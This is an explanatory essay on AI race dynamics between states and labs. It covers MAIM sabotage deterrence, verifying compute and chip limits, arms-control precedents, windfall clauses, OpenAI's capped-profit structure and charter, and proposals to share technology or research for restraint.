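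*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion. Abecassis thinks that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, and that delay alone wouldn't deter a state hoping for world dominance. In the policy exercises he took part in, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but AI development only slowed down. To deter a determined rival, a state would probably have to threaten damage beyond the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely.

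Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. A state that expects sabotage if it uses the most dangerous methods has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also spend money on protection instead of research. If it protects its project heavily and refuses to talk, other states learn something about its intentions.

### Seeing the project and drawing the line

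Deterrence by sabotage, unlike deterrence by submarine patrols, requires a state to know exactly what its rival is building, because it has to act before the rival's project succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states would struggle to know when to act. They can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

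A state might see China buying many chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack without cause. Or it might miss a real breakthrough. Spying could reduce these errors, but an agent who can observe a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

Secrecy would also make joint restraint harder to sustain. It does so in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, which they think might apply to the United States and China as well.

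Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopted their proposals. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

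Even with good information, a state must decide what would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of a threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI objects that this threshold comes very late and that a developer could approach it in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Navies similarly built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit. AI already helps build its successors, so states would have to agree how much automation is too much.

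Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. They also say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But vagueness is riskier when the forbidden activity is a gradual extension of normal business, because a government that would know it had attacked a power grid may not know when its companies' research has begun to frighten a rival.

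### Whether the threat makes an early attack more likely

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear balance was stable because each side's forces could survive an attack, so attacking early gained nothing. MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable, and sabotage works only if it comes before the project succeeds. A state that is unsure how far along its rival is may therefore feel pressure to act early. The rival may expect this and act first, as in the example of nuclear forces before submarines.

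MAIM also does badly on both of Jervis's variables. The threat works only if attack has the advantage, and outsiders can't easily tell a defensive project from a bid for dominance, because the same data centre can serve customers or develop a more powerful AI. Sabotage is ambiguous too, since a state could use it to prevent a rival's dominance or to secure its own. In the simplest of Root's models of competition between the United States and China, the two countries would be better off if they both cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other whatever the other does. The possibility of striking first makes the later versions less stable.

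Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM works by stopping a project, so critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state doesn't need to retaliate or even know who attacked it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the comparison is little evidence of how either would respond to an attack by the other.

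They also advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would have to rest on threats of military attack, which would be dangerously unstable. The advice is hard to follow, though, because a company that leaves itself open to a rival state is also easier for criminals to rob.

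### The debate in 2026

By 2026 the main alternative to MAIM was to make AI projects and societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Resilience is almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise, since it makes sabotage less rewarding by making it less likely to work.

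Resilience would reduce the gain from attacking first, but it wouldn't slow the development of dangerous AI. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains complete dominance at a single moment. That assumption looks less secure now that AI is speeding up AI research.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the state that might resort to sabotage.

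| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% | Even superintelligence might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation and a wider war |
| The United States backs down | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing or refuse to look weak |

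Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgments, and they aren't independent, since China is less likely to use sabotage if it expects the United States to fight. Delaney also treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it should as separate questions. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger may not.

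The disagreement depends heavily on whether superintelligence could stop a country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might, if one state had sole control of it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that a country behind in AI could probably protect enough of its nuclear forces to strike back. If he is right, the submarines and other survivable weapons of the Cold War still limit what a country could gain by building superintelligence first, and its rivals have less reason to sabotage its efforts.

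Governments may not have settled on an answer. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event. He recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it hold talks with China about the subject. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

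## Letting rivals see restraint: disclosure and verification

Many people who would accept a pause in AI development doubt that their rivals would keep to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might continue. Verification, or outside checks that a competitor is keeping its promises, could reduce this doubt. It works mainly by shortening the time a cheater has to get ahead before being detected.

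### What a cheat gains before anyone notices

Suppose the two developers receive the original game's payoffs every month. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. They agree to be careful for a year, and a developer that discovers cheating goes fast for the rest of the year. If one cheats from the start and the other takes *L* months to discover it, the cheater earns 4*L* + 2(12 − *L*) = 24 + 2*L* over the year. Keeping the agreement would earn it 36, so cheating earns more only if it stays hidden for more than six months.

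The careful developer earns 1 a month until it discovers the cheating and 2 a month afterwards, or 24 − *L* in total. It would have earned 24 by racing from the start, so it loses *L* points by trusting a cheat. The last column shows how confident a developer must be in its rival to do better by keeping the agreement.

| Delay before discovery | Gain from cheating on a careful rival | Cost of trusting a cheat | Confidence needed |
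|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −10 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 months | −6 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 months | −2 | 5 | 71% |
| 7 months | +2 | 7 | None is enough |

Faster discovery thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although the monthly payoffs are the same as before.

This calculation assumes that a cheat loses its advantage as soon as its rival responds. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the advantage lasts. A firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, after a fixed delay *L*. During that delay, a cheat advances at speed 1 and its rival at the safe speed *g*, so the cheat's lead at discovery is *L*(1 − *g*). If *L* is six months and *g* is one half, the cheat gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which its rival can't close even if it then races too.

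The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard above the safety threshold. The limits below use the profit figures from the earlier examples and a discount rate of 3.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing can't last at any delay |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

One unit of delay is the time a racing firm takes to raise its capability by one unit, so these figures can't be converted into months. But they show that verification matters most when the hazard is moderate, because an agreement's survival then depends on how quickly cheating is discovered.

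### Weapons that rivals could count

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that large warships didn't require any. Shipyards built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers would reveal a violation long before the ship was ready to fight.

Nuclear missiles were harder to count before satellites could photograph their silos. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze, but they reached a similar agreement in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. Each country also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. But satellite photographs couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, which helps explain why the 1972 agreement left warheads unlimited.

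Seismometers helped nuclear rivals verify limits on each other's tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect one another's explosions from a distance. Underground tests remained legal because seismometers couldn't reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could have settled doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union offered at most three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. Seismology improved, and in 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A worldwide network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, although the treaty has never come into force.

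Some weapons were too small or mobile for satellites to track. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Trucks could move these missiles at night, so both countries had to admit inspectors. An agreement that both sides can check may still end when one loses interest in it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the parties have since abandoned the INF Treaty, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

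### When inspection is itself a threat

States sign few arms agreements, even though inspectors could expose secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating may also see how to defeat that state. Verification therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

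Suppose a state will sign an arms agreement only if it expects to detect 80 percent of violations. If its satellites can do that alone, it needs no inspectors. But if it needs inspectors, and its rival can safely allow only enough access to detect 60 percent, the two states can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off without the arms race. An inspection method that exposes fewer of the rival's secrets could make an agreement possible.

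Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

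Britain faced a milder version of the problem between the world wars. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspections. The British government refused inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while protecting military secrets. Early in the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. Under the narrower final treaty, American inspectors could monitor one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type but didn't reveal the design of permitted ones.

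These cases fit the theory well, but they are few and have other possible explanations. The Soviet Union accepted inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, so the change in leadership may have mattered as much as a new sensor. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible.

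Coe and Vaynman expect a severe conflict between transparency and security when the activity being limited resembles ordinary business and other secrets are kept in the same place. AI data centres meet both conditions, because they also serve customers and may hold the model itself and the methods that produced it. An inspector who learns a better training method can pass it to a rival developer, which can use it at once, whereas exploiting a missile's weakness still requires an attack.

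One remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest is a third party that sees everything but tells the other side only whether the host is complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and could keep secrets.

### Why information can make a race safer or more dangerous

Transparency might also backfire by showing rivals how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams often take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, but they studied different information, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

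In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams may learn how capable they are before the race. Each then chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others choose. A team can use the information only to judge how much it would gain by cutting precautions. If it knows it is almost level with its rival, it can see that a small cut could decide the race. The information can't expose cheating, because the teams have made no promises and can't respond to each other's choices.

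Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams. The wider the range of capabilities, the more winning depends on ability rather than on skipping precautions.

| | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

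In both rows, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Once each team knows its own capability, though, sharing that knowledge can help. In the second row, a team that can see it is at least 0.5 ahead takes every precaution, because its rival has nothing to gain by overtaking it. Without that information, a team is never confident enough of its lead to take every precaution.

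The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model start level and know it. They need to learn whether a rival has since sped up, and this information arrives during the race, when they can still deter cheating by threatening to speed up themselves. Learning about a rival's ability can therefore encourage a race, whereas learning about its conduct would discourage it.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) helps explain why even information about ability can have opposite effects. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to cut safety, while one that learns the race is close has more. Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence leaves more room for a pause, because neither country can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

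A verifier of AI agreements should therefore report whether a company has kept within the limit and, where possible, keep the company's exact capabilities private. If the limit is a level of capability, a report of compliance still reveals that the company is below it. AI companies already learn roughly where their rivals stand from their rivals' released models, so the main secret left to protect or disclose is how far the unreleased models have advanced.

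### Finding the chips

Chips and data centres are the easiest part of AI development to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known ones are used within the rules. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

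Finding chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the chips in specific facilities, although it looked only for large facilities.

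Satellites find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table gives sizes in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of data centre | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

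In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't involve hiding, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Inspectors can also check whether chips are where their owners say they are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They think the same methods could later support international agreements.

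| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | In use for export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Fairly established |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Fairly invasive, but only to set up | Fairly established |
| Inspection in person | High | Invasive | Established |
| Asking at random for a chip to be returned | High | Fairly invasive | New |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | Not invasive | New |

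The timing method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The check reassures an inspector about the chip's location while revealing almost nothing about what it is computing. But nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls.

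In-person inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Knowing where a chip is doesn't show whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Koopmanschap and Barten describe several ways to check, including measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic, repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the results match, and having the developer produce a mathematical proof of what it trained. They consider the combined methods technically sufficient for known sites, mainly because inspectors could shut a site down if doubts remained.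 Relying on shutdowns is a weak basis for an agreement meant to let ordinary work continue, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't finished developing the less drastic methods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes AI verification as a field that has only recently emerged. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers whether inspectors could check training data, for example to enforce a limit on text written by other AI systems. It concludes that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research before anyone can use them.

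Another difficulty is that inspectors need some measure of how capable unreleased models are. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed using it in shared limits on development. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

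Testing finished models would capture those gains, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn of its progress. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

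An early example shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which satellites could not have revealed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

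This is an example of Coe and Vaynman's conflict, and the solution resembled their third party. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment of the evidence they can't see. Even with access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a company report that relied heavily on private evidence, including Anthropic's own tests and monitoring. American companies might accept a body like METR as a referee, but the Chinese government has less reason to trust an American organisation.

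### What better algorithms do to limits on computing power

Many proposed agreements limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model. Kaplan's article weakens the case for such limits. It reports that better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

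Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training above a set number of operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. The two proposals with the highest limits would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but would also require a licence above 10^25. A government could choose a lower limit, but it would then have to watch more developers and smaller sites.

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency could be enough to hide a training run from satellites. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. If better algorithms allowed the same capability with 10^25, 1,000 chips could do the work in the same time. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips, but a site with 1,000 looks like a hospital or hotel.

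Outsiders also struggle to estimate how much computing power a model used. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Willison (2025) notes an earlier case in which Anthropic contacted a writer after publication to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. Both corrections come from the company, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need to run experiments to find better algorithms. Limiting all the computing power a company uses for research could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, whereas limiting each training run might not. But only someone with access to the company can tell which computing power is used for research.

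*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check that a company devotes, for example, 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to safety. Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Any useful discovery would then help its rivals too, which would remove much of the reason to disguise capability research as safety work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) accepts that no definition can separate the two perfectly. It favours a definition that counts some harmless work towards the limit over one that lets a company evade the limit by relabelling its work.

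Even good auditors can't inspect a data centre they don't know exists. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, a developer could work out better algorithms at a secret site and use them there. It would still want to use the monitored sites, because they have much of the computing power. Inspectors there might then notice an unfamiliar training method. But the less computing power a dangerous model needs, the less reason the developer has to use the monitored sites.

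## Sharing the prize or the research among AI developers

Verification makes cheating harder to hide. Developers would also have less reason to cheat or hurry if they lost less by coming second. They could arrange this by sharing profits, helping whoever is ahead, or sharing what they know.

### Promising away part of a windfall

A company that signed a Windfall Clause would make a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sketches brackets that work like those of an income tax, based on a company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

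| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one of their examples, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion, or about $24 billion
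- 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion

The total is about $488 billion, slightly less than 10 percent of the company's profit. Signing costs little today because such profits are so unlikely. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product, so even Apple would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the windfall clause to spread wealth and help people who lose their jobs to AI. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it would also make a race safer. They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which enmity is how much worse it is to lose to a safe rival than to win. Donations to good causes are worth as much to the loser as to the winner, so a pledge to donate narrows the gap between winning and losing.

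Take the earlier example of a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5. Suppose each company values a dollar given to good causes at 60 percent of a dollar of its own profit. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
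| 10% | 0.43 | 57% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 1 | 0% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The leader does better by giving away 71 percent of the prize than by keeping all of it. Without a pledge to share, it has to cut precautions to stay ahead, and most of the time the race ends in disaster. But the brackets in the $5 trillion example amount to a pledge of about 10 percent, which hardly changes the race. A clause meant to slow developers down would have to make them share much more of the prize than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

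Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors. However, a leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe has nothing to gain by signing. The clause also has to cover every company, because investors may prefer those that haven't signed, which can promise higher returns. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined.

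No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

The for-profit company that OpenAI set up under its non-profit parent in 2019 once capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their money, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that.

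Under the cap, investors gave up the most extreme winnings. This weakened their motive to seek total dominance, but the cap was so high that they kept nearly all the ordinary commercial reasons to hurry. It also applied to only one competitor.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary stock (OpenAI, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when a single project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. This argument is weak, because if no company dominates, profits will seldom reach the cap, and keeping it would cost investors little. Altman also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, which seems a likelier reason to offer investors simpler terms.

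OpenAI completed the change after an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the new company's stock, according to Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the foundation had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. OpenAI estimated the foundation's new stake at about $130 billion.

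The incentive to race depends mainly on who gets each extra dollar of profit. Under the cap, investors got nothing from profits above the limit. Now they and the other shareholders get about three quarters of every extra dollar, however large the total becomes, so they again stand to gain from complete dominance. But the public may receive money sooner. Beaty (2026) reports in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the foundation promised in March to give away $1 billion over the following year.

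The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained 20 concessions. One that *Not For Private Gain* (2026) considers especially important requires directors to base safety and security decisions only on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. This could restrain a hurried release even if investors wanted it. *OpenAI Report Card* doubts that it will, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

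### Promising to help a rival that is ahead

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

Here the follower gives up its chance of winning. If the leader in the example above could rely on the follower to stand aside, it could raise its safety from 0.4 to 1. The follower's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the leader's from 0.4 to 1.

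But the follower would be tempted to break its promise. Once the leader was taking every precaution, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. A leader that foresaw this would not slow down unless something forced the follower to keep its promise.

OpenAI's promise has no such enforcement. The company decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. Several rivals could also qualify at once, and the charter doesn't explain how OpenAI would choose among them. OpenAI seems unlikely to hand its work to Anthropic, the most obvious candidate. Their rivalry is so intense that, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might have come later without it. If other developers believed the promise, they might hurry to become the project that OpenAI would join.

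The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement that OpenAI published in April. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped emphasising the promise without formally withdrawing it.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could instead compensate its rival with technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal between two states racing to build transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance of power. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

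Each state in the model can do research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might turn out to be the breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance which one. The deal works as follows:

1. The follower stops its own research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same.
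3. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, both go back to racing.

The leader gives up part of its advantage in ordinary AI, and in return it is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The follower gives up its chance of the breakthrough but gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting.

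Whether both states accept a deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In Stafford and Trager's example, the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep racing if there were no deal.

| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Follower's preference | Leader's preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | Accept the deal | Share | The deal holds |
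| 3 or more | Accept the deal | Stop sharing | Race |

If the gap is too small, the follower thinks it has a good chance of winning and won't give that up. If the gap is too large, the leader expects to win anyway and sees no reason to pay. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own, so a wide gap is no longer a problem.

Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per period, the deal failed at every gap between leader and follower. The follower was willing to accept it, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

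If the leader pays the follower money to stop research but shares no technology, the deal can collapse before it starts. The gap between them would grow until the follower was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees the follower's response will stop paying even earlier. Sharing technology avoids the problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race.

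A leader that lets a follower use its AI through an online service, without revealing how the AI works, can cut off access whenever the follower stops being a threat, just as it could stop making payments.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a draft that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Many states without the weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, so the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some of these states could have built a bomb within a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

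This supports the idea that sharing technology can encourage restraint, but many countries in the treaty also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, which may explain some of their restraint. Some studies have also found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, because much of the knowledge is the same. The overlap could be greater in AI, where a method that improves an ordinary model may also help to build a dangerous one.

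No AI powers have made such a deal. The United States has instead tried to widen the gap by restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

### Publishing every discovery at once

Gan considers a fuller kind of sharing, in which every lab immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. Gan finds that the labs would then slow down to the pace a common rule would set, even though each still chose its own speed.

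Suppose one of three labs does enough extra research to finish a month earlier on its own. If it publishes everything, all three labs finish about a third of a month earlier. This changes the lab's calculation in three ways:

- Its chance of winning the prize stays at one third, because its rivals speed up as much as it does.
- Money arrives a third of a month sooner, which is worth a third of 0.25 percent.
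- The research makes all three labs' AI more dangerous, so the total danger rises by a third of what it would if every lab did the same extra research.

The benefit and the danger have both shrunk to a third, so their ratio is the same as for the whole industry. Each lab's hurdle therefore falls from 8.25 to 0.25 percent, as it would under a common rule, but nobody has to set a speed limit.

When labs publish their research, each gives up the chance to get ahead, but only because its rivals do too. A lab that published alone would help its rivals without getting anything back. Publishing also has to include capability research, because labs that shared only safety research could make one another's AI safer but would still compete for the lead.

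### What open models have done to the race

Many developers now release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This falls well short of Gan's ideal, because developers release a model only after they finish it, and often without the data, code and failed experiments that went into it.

The delays are short, but they still give the leading lab a substantial advantage. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months. With Gan's figures, a lab competing against two rivals that are level with each other has a 39 percent chance of winning the prize if it is three months ahead and a 46 percent chance if it is seven months ahead,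 compared with 33 percent when no lab can get ahead.

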